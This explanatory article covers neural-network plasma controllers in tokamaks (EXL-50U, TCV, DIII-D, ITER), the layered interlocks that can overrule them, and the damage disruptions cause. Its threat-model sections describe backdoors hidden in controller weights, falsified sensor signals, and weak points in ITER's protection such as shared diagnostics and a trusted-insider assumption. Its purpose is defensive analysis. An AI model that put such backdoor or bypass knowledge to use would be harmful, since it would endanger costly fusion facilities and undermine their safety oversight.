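# Learned plasma controllers in tokamak fusion reactors: how a faulty or compromised controller could cause a disruption

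## Tokamaks, feedback control and learned controllers: the basics

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with external magnets and a current running through the plasma itself. Physicists build tokamaks to fuse light atomic nuclei and release energy. The US Department of Energy dates the first one, the T-1 in Russia, to 1958 and describes tokamaks as the leading concept for future fusion power plants. The plasma does not stay in place by itself, so a plasma control system has to correct it hundreds to thousands of times a second. This system consists of real-time computers that turn measurements of the plasma into commands for magnets, heating and gas. Engineers have traditionally designed the rules for these corrections by hand. Since 2022, a few experimental machines have also run learned controllers, which are neural networks that set the magnet voltages or the targets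 of simpler controllers.

Wrong corrections can cause a disruption, a sudden loss of confinement in which the plasma dumps its heat and its current collapses. Disruptions are common on research machines even without a learned controller. Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, counted 95 disruptions in 251 discharges on EXL-50U, a compact machine that the Chinese company ENN operates. A discharge is one run of the machine, from the formation of the plasma to its end. Loss of control over the plasma's height caused 77% of these disruptions, and most of what follows concerns height control.

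### Holding a plasma with magnets

When a gas gets hot enough, electrons separate from atomic nuclei and the gas becomes a plasma, a mixture of charged particles. The plasma in a tokamak is nearly a million times less dense than air, according to ITER, the international tokamak under construction in France. It is also extremely hot, and ITER's *What is a tokamak?* gives 150 million °C as the temperature that fusion requires. Magnetic fields can hold the plasma away from the vessel walls because charged particles tend to follow field lines.

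The strongest magnetic field runs the long way round the ring and comes from the toroidal field coils, which encircle the tube of the ring. This field cannot confine a plasma alone. As Energy Encyclopedia's *Main Principles* explains, the field is stronger on the inner side of the ring than on the outer side, so electrons and nuclei drift in opposite directions. The separated charges create an electric field, which drives the whole plasma outwards.

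The remedy is to twist the field lines into helices, so that they wind around the tube as they go round the ring. In a tokamak, a current through the plasma does this by creating a poloidal field, which circles the tube the short way and combines with the field along the ring to form a helix. The central solenoid, a tall coil in the hole of the ring, drives the current by acting as one half of a transformer, with the plasma as the other half. ITER's *Magnets* gives the planned plasma current as 15 million amperes, sustained for 300 to 500 seconds. In every discharge, the current ramps up, stays level for a period called the flat-top, then ramps down. The plasma responds differently to the magnets in each phase, and a controller has to work in every phase it is used for.

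Another set of magnets, the poloidal field coils, shapes and positions the plasma. These coils are large horizontal rings around the machine, and they also supply a vertical field that stops the plasma ring from expanding outwards. ITER has eighteen toroidal field coils and six poloidal field coils, plus two smaller coils inside the vessel that quickly correct the plasma's height.

### Why a tall plasma performs better and falls over

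Early tokamaks held plasmas with a circular cross-section, while modern ones stretch the cross-section vertically. The elongation, κ, is roughly the height of the cross-section divided by its width. *An analytic scaling relation for the maximum tokamak elongation* (2017) cites two rules of thumb for the benefit of elongation. The time for which the plasma keeps its energy grows as κ^0.7, and the plasma pressure that a given magnetic field can support grows as 1 + κ². At κ = 1.8, the target for the ARC power plant design, the plasma would keep its energy about 1.5 times as long as a circular plasma, and the field could support roughly twice the pressure, with everything else equal.

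Stretching the plasma vertically makes its vertical position unstable. De Tommasi (2018), in *Plasma Magnetic Control in Tokamak Devices*, explains why with a model of three rings. Two fixed rings, one above and one below, represent the coils, and a ring between them that can move up and down represents the plasma. Parallel currents attract each other, so if the fixed rings carry current in the same direction as the plasma, they pull it from both ends and stretch it. The pulls cancel when the plasma is exactly halfway between the fixed rings. If the plasma moves down slightly, the lower ring pulls harder and the upper ring more weakly, so the plasma moves further down and the imbalance grows.

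While the displacement is small, it grows exponentially:

z(t) = z₀ e^(γt)

Here z₀ is the initial displacement and γ is the growth rate, per second. A moving plasma induces currents in the metal wall of the vessel, and these currents push back on the plasma. They fade because the metal has electrical resistance, so the wall slows the plasma, which lowers γ, but does not stop it. De Tommasi notes that active stabilisation would be impossible without this delay.

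The controller still has little time to correct a displacement. *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning* (Degrave, Felici and colleagues, 2022) describes a learned controller that held plasmas with growth rates from about 150 to more than 1,400 per second on TCV, a research tokamak in Lausanne. At 1,400 per second, an uncorrected displacement of 1 mm grows to about 16 mm in 2 milliseconds. The controller issued a command every 0.1 milliseconds, or about seven in the time such a displacement takes to grow by a factor of 2.7.

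How elongated a plasma can be, meaning how tall relative to its width, therefore depends largely on how good its control system is. Freidberg, Cerfon and Lee (2015), in *Tokamak elongation*, express this as a single number, the growth rate of the vertical instability multiplied by the time a magnetic field takes to pass through the wall. The wall time matters because control coils usually sit outside the wall, so their field must pass through it before it can correct the plasma. For values of this product typical of present machines, the companion paper, also titled *Tokamak elongation* (2015), calculates that feedback raises the achievable elongation from about 1.17 to 2.06 in a plasma ring of ordinary proportions. Designers accept a plasma that cannot survive without continuous correction because it performs better.

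Power plants may have less margin than research machines for controlling the plasma's vertical position. Kumar, Clauser and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the feasibility of model-based feedback control of vertical instability growth rate* that a plant may have to keep its coils outside the blanket and vessel, where they act on the plasma more weakly. If control fails, the plasma drifts into the top or bottom of the vessel. This vertical displacement event exposes the wall to heat and strong electromagnetic forces.

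### Feedback and PID control

Feedback means measuring a quantity, comparing it with a target and acting on the difference. For example, Caltech's *Cruise control* describes a device that senses a car's speed, compares it with the speed the driver has set, and speeds the car up or slows it down.

The simplest rule makes the correction proportional to the error. On a long hill this rule leaves the car slightly too slow, because the engine gets extra fuel only while an error remains. Adding up the error over time cures the problem, since even a small shortfall accumulates until the car is back at its set speed. It also helps to watch how fast the error is changing and to ease off before the car overshoots. A PID controller (proportional, integral, derivative) adds the three responses together:

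u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

Here e is the error, u is the command, and the three constants, called gains, set the weight of each term. Åström and Hägglund (2019) describe the terms as reacting to current, past and anticipated future errors, and guess that engineers install billions of such loops every year.

On EXL-50U, e is the target height minus the measured height, and u is the voltage on a coil that pushes the plasma up or down. In simulations of that machine, Xing and colleagues tested a linear quadratic regulator, a controller whose gains come from a simplified mathematical model of the plasma. They designed it on data from one discharge and ran it on a simulation of another. Without an integral term, it held the plasma persistently off target and never settled to within 5 mm. Adding the term let it settle in 79 milliseconds.

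Feedback can make a stable system unstable, and it feeds sensor noise into the system, according to lecture slides from Lund University. Instability occurs when a controller reacts too strongly or too late, so that each correction overshoots and requires a larger one in the other direction. In De Tommasi's words, "instability is always around the corner". This applies to a PID loop with badly chosen gains as much as to a neural network.

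### Reinforcement learning

A learned controller replaces the PID formula with a neural network. The network passes its inputs through layers of arithmetic whose adjustable numbers, the weights, determine the output. Reinforcement learning finds good weights through many rounds of trial and error, which would be slow on a real tokamak. TCV sustains a plasma for at most three seconds and then needs fifteen minutes to cool down and reset, according to DeepMind's *Accelerating fusion science through learned plasma control*. Training therefore takes place in a simulator, a program that computes how the plasma and the surrounding conductors respond to each command.

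The EXL-50U controller is simple enough to follow through a full cycle. The simulator gives the network an observation, which here is the plasma's displacement from the midplane. The network returns an action, a number between −1 and 1 that the software converts to a coil voltage between −180 and +180 volts. The simulator then computes the next displacement and a reward:

reward = |previous displacement| − |new displacement|

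The reward is positive when the plasma has moved closer to the midplane and negative when it has moved away. Each attempt ends after 500 steps, or earlier if the plasma strays 5 cm. The training algorithm adjusts the weights so that actions that turn out better than expected become more likely, and it limits the size of each adjustment. Training took 100,000 steps, or about ten seconds of simulated plasma time at 0.1 milliseconds per step.

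Training produces a policy, a fixed rule that maps observations to actions. The policy is optimized only for what the reward measures. The EXL-50U reward, for example, has no term for coil wear or for how close the plasma is to becoming uncontrollable. Larger projects include more in the reward. The TCV reward combined targets for position, current and shape with a large penalty whenever the simulated plasma crossed an operating limit.

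Engineers then freeze the policy, so its weights no longer change, and load it onto the control computers. On TCV, they compiled the network into a program, which the machine's control software incorporated and gave control of the coils at a set moment in the discharge. Freezing ensures that the network that runs is the one that passed the tests, and that the same inputs always give the same command, but a frozen policy cannot adjust if the real machine differs from the simulator.

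A simulation always differs somewhat from the real machine, and this simulation gap can be large. When Xing and colleagues replayed two EXL-50U discharges in simulation with their ordinary PID controller, they had to multiply the simulated height signal by 2.3 and 2.6, respectively, and add realistic noise to match the real results. Without those changes, the controller tended to lose control of one simulated plasma, although the real one had only oscillated.

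### Threat models and three ways to go wrong

A threat model describes a danger in four parts: what needs protection, who or what could harm it, what access the harm would require, and what the effect would be. For a tokamak, the thing to protect may be the inner wall, the magnets or the experimental programme. The source of harm may be a programming error, a dishonest insider or an intruder on the plant network. Access could mean access to the training code, the file that holds the weights or the link that carries sensor readings. The effect could be anything from a spoiled discharge to a damaged vessel. If any part is missing, the danger is hard to judge. For example, "someone could hack the controller" is too vague to assess without knowing what that person can reach and what the machine would then do.

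The plasma responds to the voltage on the coils regardless of what produced it, so very different causes can lead to the same disruption. Three cases still need separate treatment, because a protection that works in one may be useless in another.

A faulty controller behaves wrongly without anyone intending harm. The reward may have left something out, the software may contain a mistake, or the plasma may enter conditions that training did not cover. A mild example occurred on EXL-50U. In one discharge, the frozen policy held the plasma close to the midplane for 100 milliseconds while the plasma current was near its flat-top. When the current began to ramp down, the plasma drifted away from the midplane and its oscillation grew under the same policy. Xing and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the model and the machine. Faults of this sort are the easiest to test for, since engineers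 can think of the conditions that expose them and try them.

Tampering before deployment means that someone with access to the simulator, the reward, the training process or the finished weights deliberately changes what the controller does. The change may be a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen input pattern is present, so ordinary tests can miss it. An attacker could also alter a PID controller, but an engineer can check whether its three gains make sense. An engineer would learn very little from reading the TCV policy's 266,280 adjustable numbers.

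An attacker can interfere with a sound controller while the machine is running, either by falsifying the measurements it receives or by altering its program or commands. Feedback control is vulnerable to false measurements because the controller corrects the measured value and has no other information about the plasma. Suppose the height signal is 2 cm too high. A well-tuned PID controller will lower the plasma until the signal shows zero, then hold it 2 cm below the midplane while its measured error is zero. A learned controller that relies on the same signal is open to the same error, and inspecting its weights would not reveal the problem. Detecting it requires a second measurement that the attacker has not compromised.

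## How measurements become coil commands, and which systems can overrule them

The EXL-50U controller turns one measurement into one voltage. Larger tokamaks use several control loops that run at different speeds, and other systems can limit these loops' commands or take over control of the machine. DIII-D, a mid-size tokamak that General Atomics runs in San Diego for the US Department of Energy, shows how the loops work together. ITER's design shows how engineers can separate control from protection, although ITER has not yet made a plasma.

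### One control cycle on DIII-D

Each cycle starts with magnetic sensors. A magnetic probe measures the field at one place near the plasma. A flux loop, a wire that runs around the machine, measures the magnetic flux, which is the total field passing through the loop. Other sensors measure the currents in the coils and in the plasma. No sensor measures the plasma's shape, so the computers work it out from the field outside the plasma.

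The usual method is equilibrium reconstruction. In a steady plasma, magnetic forces balance the outward push of the pressure, and the Grad-Shafranov equation expresses this balance for a ring-shaped plasma:

R ∂/∂R (1/R · ∂ψ/∂R) + ∂²ψ/∂Z² = −4π² (μ₀R² dp/dψ + F dF/dψ)

Here R is the distance from the machine's central axis, Z is the height, p is the pressure, μ₀ is a physical constant, and F is R multiplied by the field along the ring. The main unknown is ψ, the flux through a horizontal circle of radius R at height Z. The magnetic sensors do not measure p or F inside the plasma either, so a reconstruction code searches for the approximate solution that best fits the measurements. The result is a map of ψ, and the plasma's boundary is the outermost contour that closes without hitting the wall. Many plasma boundaries have an X-point, where the contour crosses itself because the poloidal field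 is zero.

DIII-D reconstructs the plasma boundary with a code called rtEFIT. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), who describe the machine's control chain and a learned replacement for part of it, report that such codes take 1 to 2 milliseconds per step. The shape controller then compares the reconstructed boundary with target points chosen by physicists. Flux is the same everywhere on the boundary, so if the flux at a target point differs from the boundary value, the boundary is in the wrong place there. Separate PID controllers turn these errors into commands for 18 shaping coils. The shape loop runs at 4 kHz, or once every 250 microseconds, which is shorter than the reported reconstruction time, so successive cycles presumably share parts of the same solution.

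Height needs a faster response. At the highest growth rate in the TCV experiments, 1,400 per second, a displacement grows by about 42% in 250 microseconds but by only 7% in 50. DIII-D has a separate vertical loop that runs at 20 kHz, or once every 50 microseconds. It skips the reconstruction and estimates the plasma's height as a weighted sum of probe readings:

z ≈ w₁b₁ + w₂b₂ + … + wₙbₙ

The b's are the readings and the w's are fixed weights. This estimate is cruder than one obtained by solving the Grad-Shafranov equation, but it takes only a few multiplications. A PID controller converts the estimate into commands for the vertical control coils.

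The control system adds the commands from the two loops and passes the sum to the power system. Neither loop can block the other's commands. If the shape loop pushes the plasma the wrong way, the vertical loop can only push back, and only as hard as its coils and power supplies allow.

In the last step, electronic switches called choppers set the voltage on each coil by letting through part of the supply voltage. A chopper accepts a command between −10 and +10, but the resulting voltage is not simply proportional to the command, because it also depends on the coil current and the supply. A patch panel determines which coils are active and which way their current flows, and engineers sometimes rearrange it between discharges, so the same command can have a different effect on a different day. Some coils also share a connection with no path to ground, so current that enters through one coil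 has to leave through another. Subbotin and colleagues tied each learned controller to one patch panel arrangement. Running a controller with another arrangement could easily produce wrong commands even if the network itself had no fault.

Their network replaces rtEFIT, the comparison with target points, and the PID shape controllers. It reads the probes, flux loops and coil currents directly and sends a command to the choppers every 250 microseconds. It can take over mid-discharge, and operators can run it with or without the 20 kHz vertical loop. Engineers can still reconstruct the boundary separately to check the result, but the network's commands don't depend on that reconstruction.

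### From hardware commands to physics goals

A plasma control system also uses heating and gas to manage the plasma's internal profiles, meaning how quantities such as temperature vary from the centre to the edge. *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* (Rothstein, Farre-Kaga et al., 2025) presents PACMAN, a framework for running machine-learning models on the tokamak, and sorts the algorithms into three levels.

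Level 1 works closest to the hardware. It reads voltages from the sensors and calculates, for example, the voltage a power supply must deliver to produce a desired coil current. Level 2 converts raw data into physical quantities and general requests into more specific ones. Level 3 works to meet a physics target, such as a particular plasma pressure. Measurements travel up the levels and commands travel down. If a Level 3 controller requests a certain heating-beam power, a Level 2 algorithm works out when each beam should switch on and off, and Level 1 produces the signals for the hardware.

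Rothstein and colleagues compare this to the people in a control room. Engineers look after the equipment, physics operators run the machine, and experimentalists ask the operators for the plasma they want. An operator may answer that the machine can't produce it, and a Level 2 algorithm can similarly reject a request for beam power above its configured limits.

Time scales also differ between levels. Gas valves can affect the plasma in about 1 millisecond. Heating beams and microwaves need about 10 milliseconds, because they produce intermediate powers by switching on and off, and the plasma responds to their average power. Steering a microwave mirror takes about 100 milliseconds. PACMAN aims for cycles of 5 to 50 milliseconds, and its designers consider it unsuitable for vertical displacement events, which can develop in less than a millisecond. So a wrong command at Level 3 usually leaves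 more time to correct it than a wrong voltage on a vertical control coil does, and it passes through more software that could reject it.

The levels are only a convention, though. The idea came from NSTX, a tokamak at Princeton, and DIII-D does not enforce it. Some DIII-D algorithms span two levels. The network that Subbotin and colleagues tested goes further, taking in nearly raw sensor values and outputting chopper commands, which leaves little room for a Level 2 algorithm to reject anything.

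Commands are still limited in size. Rothstein and colleagues apply final minimum and maximum values to gas valve voltages, heating power, mirror angles and the currents in some correction coils, and they note that many such limits also exist lower in the hierarchy. A size limit cannot block a command that is within range but has the wrong sign. EXL-50U permits both +180 and −180 volts, and if the plasma has drifted from the midplane, one of them will push it farther away. These limits are also part of the plasma control system, so someone who could alter the controller might be able to alter them too.

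### ITER's control, interlock and safety tiers

ITER separates its protection systems from conventional control. *ITER – Control System & Commissioning Progress* (Grillot, 2025) describes three tiers. Conventional control runs the machine in normal operation. Interlocks block or stop equipment to prevent damage to the machine, a function ITER's engineers call investment protection. Safety systems protect people and the environment. Each tier has local systems in individual plants, such as the magnets or the cooling water, and central systems that coordinate them. The interlocks and safety systems have their own networks.

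Public descriptions of this design span ten years, and the older ones can be misleading. *ITER Central Interlock System* (ITER Organization, 2016) required the fast interlocks to respond in less than 1 millisecond, while *Advancing the ITER interlock system* (Brans, 2020) gave their response time as 100 to 300 milliseconds. The newest, *Configurable real-time emergency pulse termination system for investment protection* (Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), describes a central interlock controller that repeats its checks every 100 microseconds.

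According to Karkinsky, Marqueta and colleagues, in *Assessing NI FPGA-based platform with MXIe interface for use in ITER*, the 2016 interlocks were pure logic that matched events to actions, but in 2021 they took over detecting dangerous plasma events and controlling the disruption mitigation system, which injects frozen material into a failing plasma. An earlier concept by Pautasso, de Vries and colleagues, in *The ITER disruption mitigation trigger*, left the decision to fire that system to either the Plasma Control System or the Central Interlock System.

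The Plasma Control System belongs to the conventional tier. According to *Status of the ITER Plasma Control System design*, its first version has to cover magnetic control, fuelling, microwave heating and some disruption avoidance. It also has its own backup, exception handling, which changes the control actions when something unexpected happens. *Preliminary exception handling analysis for the ITER plasma control system* describes exception handling as a necessary support for continuous control, but this backup is part of the system it backs up.

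Engineers have now tried this system on a real plasma. ITER Organization's *On KSTAR, ITER's plasma control system successfully takes charge* (2026) describes 38 pulses on the Korean tokamak KSTAR in March 2026. The plasmas carried a little over 0.2 million amperes and lasted about a second, far short of the current and duration planned for ITER. The campaign tested timing, start-up and integration, and ITER's engineers plan to add more control functions in later campaigns.

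Each plant interlock protects one plant. The magnet interlocks, for example, detect a quench, in which part of a superconducting coil stops superconducting and heats up rapidly. The fastest detectors sample voltages 1,000 times a second and must request a discharge in less than 1.5 seconds, according to ITER Organization's *Magnet protection system to step into the spotlight*. The request travels through one of 21 discharge loops, hardwired circuits that link the detectors, the power converters and the resistors that absorb the coil's energy. When a detector opens the loop, the signal reaches every linked device almost at once. The coil is then cut off from its power converter and no longer responds to the Plasma Control System, so the plasma can be lost.

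If a fault in one plant requires action in another, the Central Interlock System receives the event from the first plant's interlock and sends a request to the second. According to Brans, this happens automatically, but operators in the control room can still take corrective action.

The Advanced Protection System covers dangers that depend on the plasma's state or on several parts of the machine together. ITER Organization's *Advanced Protection System Development* (2025), a specification for contractors, lists four subsystems that must work when commissioning of the superconducting magnets begins. They cover structural loads on the magnets, magnet overheating, microwave heating, and the limits and time windows within which a pulse may run. In most cases the system only detects an event, and other interlocks respond to it. For disruption mitigation, it also controls the equipment.

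The safety tier exists to protect people rather than the inner wall or the magnets. Its nuclear part has about 300 functions and more than 40,000 signals, and the French nuclear regulator has to license it. Another part protects workers from hazards that do not involve radiation. A wrong coil command could do expensive damage without requiring the safety systems to act, provided that it endangered nobody.

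EAST, a tokamak in China, already has a similar division between local and central protection. *The upgrade of EAST Safety and Interlock system* (2020) describes local interlocks in each plant and a central system that acts through them. A fast module reads quantities such as plasma current and density and can stop the plasma or discharge the poloidal field coils. For two of the heating systems, custom hardware acts when a signal exceeds a preset threshold.

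### When the interlocks take over

ITER's interlocks can end a pulse immediately, but doing so puts large mechanical and thermal loads on the machine, so for less urgent events they first give the Plasma Control System time to shut down the plasma in a controlled way. Karkinsky, Carvalho and colleagues call the function that manages this period "emergency pulse termination".

Every interlock event has one of 42 stop codes, and a table assigns each code deadlines for up to 32 protective actions, such as switching off the heating, firing the disruption mitigation system and discharging the coils. Each action has a countdown, which drops to a new event's deadline if that is shorter than the time left. For example, if one event allows 60 seconds before a fast coil discharge and a worse event 10 seconds later allows only 5, the countdown drops from 50 seconds to 5. A later event with a longer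 deadline would not extend it. The stop codes stay active until the pulse has ended.

The Plasma Control System receives the active stop codes and tries to shut down the plasma before the countdown reaches zero. If it succeeds, the plasma current is gone, the coils are discharged and the heating is off. If it fails, the interlocks act. In an immediate termination, they discharge the coils through resistors as fast as possible while the disruption mitigation system shuts down the plasma. The Plasma Control System, including any learned controller inside it, is no longer in control at that point.

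The interlock controller also monitors a heartbeat, a regular signal from the Plasma Control System. It can use this signal to detect that the control system has stopped, but not that a running system is sending wrong voltages to the coils. Protection then depends on some measured quantity crossing a limit that another part of the interlocks monitors.

Engineers have built a prototype of this controller and tested it on a platform that imitates real operation. They still have to verify much of its fault tolerance and decide how operators will set the deadlines. They have some time, since Nuclear Engineering International gives 2034 as the start of substantial plasma research at ITER and 2039 as the date for full operation.

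### How independent the layers are

The ITER Organization describes the interlock and safety systems as fully independent in their actions and decoupled from CODAC, the central control software that includes the Plasma Control System. This is largely right about stopping a pulse, since the interlocks can end one without a command from the Plasma Control System. The core of the fast interlocks runs on redundant pairs of FPGAs, chips that engineers configure to carry out fixed logic very quickly. The magnets' discharge loops do not need a central computer.

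The Advanced Protection System is less independent in the information it uses, because it gets many of its measurements from ITER's diagnostics through CODAC. The 2025 specification treats this as a risk, and under it contractors must isolate critical functions from these inputs. Complex calculations of the plasma's state may run on ordinary computers as "semi-trusted codes", but the core protection logic must stay on the FPGAs. This separation limits how a software fault can affect the logic, but it doesn't correct false measurements.

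*Design, integration and testing of the ITER magnetics diagnostics embedded processing system* describes a single magnetic diagnostic system that supplies the Plasma Control System with the plasma's position, shape and vertical velocity, and the interlocks with the plasma current for machine protection. Although the two receive different quantities and the system validates its signals first, a fault or an intruder in this shared equipment could affect both the controller and part of its protection, which a fault in the controller alone could not.

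Settings also link the tiers. An interlock needs thresholds, such as the highest plasma current allowed in a given experiment, and some of these must change with the experimental plan. In *Integrated Supervision for Conventional and Machine-Protection Configuration Parameters at ITER* (2021), Karkinsky, Van Herck and colleagues explained how the supervision software that prepares ordinary control settings could also handle interlock settings. The interlock accepts them only if their hash, a short digital fingerprint, matches one that arrives separately through the interlock system's own command protocol. The 2026 design uses the same two routes for its table of deadlines. The check protects well against corrupted data, but the 2021 design does not account for a dishonest insider, because it assumes a secure network on which every participant is known and has no malicious intent.

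### Where a neural network can sit

Whether another system can overrule a network depends mostly on the network's role in the control system, and much less on how it was trained. A network that replaces reconstruction estimates the plasma's shape or profiles but issues no commands. Other controllers use its estimate as a measurement. DIII-D already has a learned model, RTCAKENN, that supplies plasma profiles every 5 milliseconds. A wrong estimate can make a sound controller act wrongly, just as a false height signal would.

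A learned controller in a fast loop sets coil voltages, and few checks can intervene before they take effect. A supervisory controller instead sends requests for heating power, gas or a plasma shape to lower-level algorithms, which carry them out. Rothstein and colleagues ran a learned supervisory controller on DIII-D that requested beam and microwave power every 50 milliseconds.

An alarm network estimates how likely an instability or a disruption is. On DIII-D, one predictor outputs the probability of a tearing mode, an instability that breaks up the plasma's nested magnetic surfaces. Simple threshold logic then uses that probability to redirect the microwaves. ITER's engineers are also looking at alarms, and the programme for the 2026 IEEE Real Time Conference session *Real Time Diagnostics, Digital Twin, Control, Monitoring, Safety and Security* included an evaluation of APODIS, a machine-learning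 disruption predictor, within ITER's real-time framework.

The logic that receives an alarm can ignore a false one if other evidence contradicts it, but a missed alarm leaves it nothing to overrule, so only a second detector can help. This problem would be more serious if an alarm network ever joined the interlocks, because the only automatic layer above it would then be the safety tier, which is not meant to protect the machine.

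| Position | What the network commands | Example | What can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacing reconstruction | Nothing directly; other controllers act on its estimates | Plasma profiles on DIII-D, every 5 ms | Validity checks in the controllers that use the estimate; interlocks, once a limit is crossed |
| Fast loop | Coil voltages or chopper settings | Shape control on DIII-D, every 250 µs | Limits in the power system; on ITER, plant interlocks and the central interlocks. A separate vertical loop can oppose the network but not overrule it |
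| Supervisory goal-setter | Targets for heating, gas or shape | Heating control on DIII-D, every 50 ms | Level 2 algorithms, which can reject a request; command limits; interlocks |
| Alarm | Nothing directly, or a preset response when a threshold is crossed | Tearing-mode prediction on DIII-D | For a false alarm, the logic that receives it; for a missed alarm, only an independent detector |

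## What happens in a disruption and what it can damage

The worst thing a plasma controller can usually do to a tokamak is cause a disruption. Disruptions are seldom serious on small and medium machines, as Bandaru, Hoelzl and colleagues note in *Axisymmetric predictions for mitigated and vertically unstable disruptions in ITER* (2024). A disruption on ITER could melt parts of the wall and push on the vessel with a force equal to the weight of more than 1,000 tonnes. The *Report of the US ITER Research Program Research Needs Workshop* (2023) describes disruptions as the largest threat to ITER's research programme.

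In a disruption, the plasma loses its heat first (the thermal quench) and then its current (the current quench). According to *ITER Disruption Mitigation System Design and Application Strategy*, ITER's full-power plasma, a mixture of deuterium and tritium carrying 15 million amperes (15 MA), will hold about 350 megajoules (MJ) of heat. That is roughly the energy in ten litres of petrol. The heat causes damage because the plasma releases it very quickly onto a small area.

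### Precursors

Disruptions usually begin with an equipment failure or with a plasma too close to an operating limit, according to *Fragmentation Analysis of Cryogenic Pellets for Disruption Mitigation* (2022). Either can allow an instability to grow, such as a tearing mode that stops rotating with the plasma (a locked mode). Impurities can also cause a disruption by radiating away the plasma's heat. Some of these problems develop slowly enough for the control system to react. A warning of 50 to 100 milliseconds is enough to end the plasma gracefully, according to *Benchmarking Sensor Robustness in Plasma Diagnostic Models* (2026).

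A vertical displacement event can come before or after the thermal quench. In a hot event, the plasma moves while it is still hot, and touching the wall triggers the thermal quench. In a cold event, the plasma loses its heat first and then drifts. A controller that stops tracking the plasma's height correctly would cause a hot event.

### The thermal quench

In a healthy plasma, each magnetic field line stays on one of many nested surfaces, and heat crosses slowly from one surface to the next. Large instabilities tangle the lines, so that a single line can run from the hot centre to the edge. Electrons moving along it carry the heat out within milliseconds. *Runaway electron generation in ITER mitigated disruptions with improved physics models* (Votta, Artola and colleagues, 2026) assumes 1 to 3 milliseconds for ITER, based on extrapolation from experiments. If 350 MJ left the plasma in 3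 milliseconds, the average power would exceed 100 gigawatts.

Even a plasma with much less heat can melt metal. *3D modelling of thermal loads during unmitigated vertical displacement events* (Artola, Redl and colleagues, 2026) simulated a 15 MA ITER plasma that held only 25 MJ of heat and drifted into the top of the vessel. The thermal quench took about 6 milliseconds and deposited up to 4 MJ per square metre on the worst-hit area. The surface of one tungsten wall panel melted for about 2 milliseconds. The heat fell unevenly around the ring, and the temperature at the worst spot rose about 3.5 times as much as it would have with an even load.

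A plasma with 350 MJ could do considerably more damage. Artola and colleagues expect it to be extremely rare for ITER to lose control of such a plasma's height without disruption mitigation, but this depends on the mitigation system working when the controller fails.

### The current quench, and why its speed matters

After the thermal quench, the plasma can no longer carry its current easily. Its electrical resistivity η rises as the temperature T falls:

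η ∝ T^(−3/2)

In the simulations by Bandaru and colleagues, the centre of the plasma cools from about 170 million °C to about 230,000 °C. By this formula, its resistivity rises about 20,000-fold. The current then decays, and the energy in its magnetic field turns into heat, which the plasma radiates or conducts to the wall.

Estimates of this magnetic energy vary. Slides by Lehnen, a physicist who worked on ITER's disruption mitigation, give 395 MJ inside the vessel, while *Modelling of shattered pellet injection experiments on the ASDEX Upgrade tokamak* (2023) gives up to 1,300 MJ for the whole poloidal field. In the simulation by Artola and colleagues, a current quench lasting 240 milliseconds deposited 637 MJ. These figures are probably compatible, because part of the field lies outside the vessel and a slow quench allows more of the energy from that part to enter through the wall.

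ITER's current quench has to last between 50 and 150 milliseconds. If it is faster, the rapidly changing magnetic field induces strong eddy currents in the surrounding metal. The tokamak's own field exerts a force on these currents, and therefore on the metal. A drop from 15 MA to zero in 50 milliseconds averages 300 MA per second.

The parts at risk are the blanket modules, blocks about half a metre thick that line the vessel. *The interaction of the ITER first wall with magnetic perturbations* (2020) explains that a fast quench can put excessive force on individual modules instead of passing the load to the vessel. It calls the 50-millisecond limit subtle because it is unclear how much a faster quench would increase the overall force on the modules.

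If the quench is too slow, the plasma has time to drift into the wall while it still carries a large current. Part of that current then flows through the vessel, which creates a different set of forces. Cooling the plasma to about 230,000 °C makes the current decay in less than 150 milliseconds and avoids most of this problem, but rapid cooling also makes runaway electrons more likely.

### Halo currents

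When a drifting plasma touches the wall, its outermost field lines end on metal. A current, called a halo current, can then flow along these lines into the wall, through the vessel and back into the plasma. It lasts while the plasma touches the wall and still carries current, which can be tens to hundreds of milliseconds.

Where a halo current crosses the magnetic field at a right angle, the force on the metal is

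F = I · L · B

Here I is the current, L is the length of its path through the metal, and B is the field strength. For example, 1 MA flowing along 1 metre of metal in ITER's field of about 5.3 tesla would produce a force of about 5.3 million newtons, equal to the weight of about 540 tonnes.

Eddy currents in the vessel add to the force and outlast the plasma. *Complete 3D MHD simulations of the current quench phase* (2021) calculates vertical forces of 11 to 14 million newtons on ITER's wall in mitigated disruptions, building up over about half a second. If the currents are stronger on one side of the ring, they can also push the vessel sideways. Such asymmetry is common. Xing and colleagues cite a database of 4,854 disruptions on JET, a large tokamak in England that closed in 2023. About 41% of those disruptions developed strong asymmetries in the plasma current.

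The heat tends to land where the halo current enters the wall. In the ITER simulation, the current quench deposited about 20 MJ per square metre on the worst-hit areas, five times as much as the thermal quench. The worst melting occurred at the edges of panels near the upper ports and lasted several tens of milliseconds. On the main panel surfaces, melting was localised and typically lasted less than 20 milliseconds.

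Artola and colleagues tested their method on two JET discharges, and it correctly reproduced the lack of melting at 1.1 MA and the melting of beryllium at 2.2 MA. In the 2.2 MA discharge, the thermal quench heated the surface, and the current quench then took it past the melting point. Neither phase alone would have caused significant melting, so a plasma that is still hot when it reaches the wall can cause damage that a cold plasma with the same current would not.

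ITER's change of wall material from beryllium, which melts at 1,287 °C, to tungsten, which melts at 3,422 °C, has reduced the danger from heat. Calculations for the beryllium wall predicted melting in vertical displacement events above 7 MA. With tungsten, Jachmich and colleagues put the current above which ITER must mitigate heat from the magnetic field at 11 MA. The limits on electromagnetic forces have not changed, and ITER may need to control the speed of the current quench from 8.4 MA, so forces may now become a problem at a lower plasma current than melting does.

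### Runaway electrons

A falling plasma current induces an electric field along the ring. This field accelerates electrons, while collisions slow them down. Fast electrons lose less energy to collisions than slow ones, so an electron above a critical speed keeps gaining energy until it moves at almost the speed of light.

The first runaways, called the seed, come from several sources. Some are electrons that were already fast before the thermal quench and had no time to slow down. In a deuterium-tritium plasma, tritium decay supplies others, and gamma rays from the wall knock more electrons to high energy. Each runaway can then hit a slower electron hard enough to make it run away too, so the number grows exponentially in what physicists call an avalanche.

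How far the avalanche can grow depends on Δψ, the change in poloidal magnetic flux during the current quench. Votta and colleagues use the approximate rule

avalanche gain ∝ 10^(Δψ / 5 Wb)

where Wb stands for webers, the unit of magnetic flux. Each additional 5 webers multiplies the potential gain by 10. A larger plasma current makes more flux available, so small tokamaks reveal little about how severe the problem will be on ITER. In one of the simulated ITER cases, the number of runaways grew by a factor of about 100 billion within 40 milliseconds.

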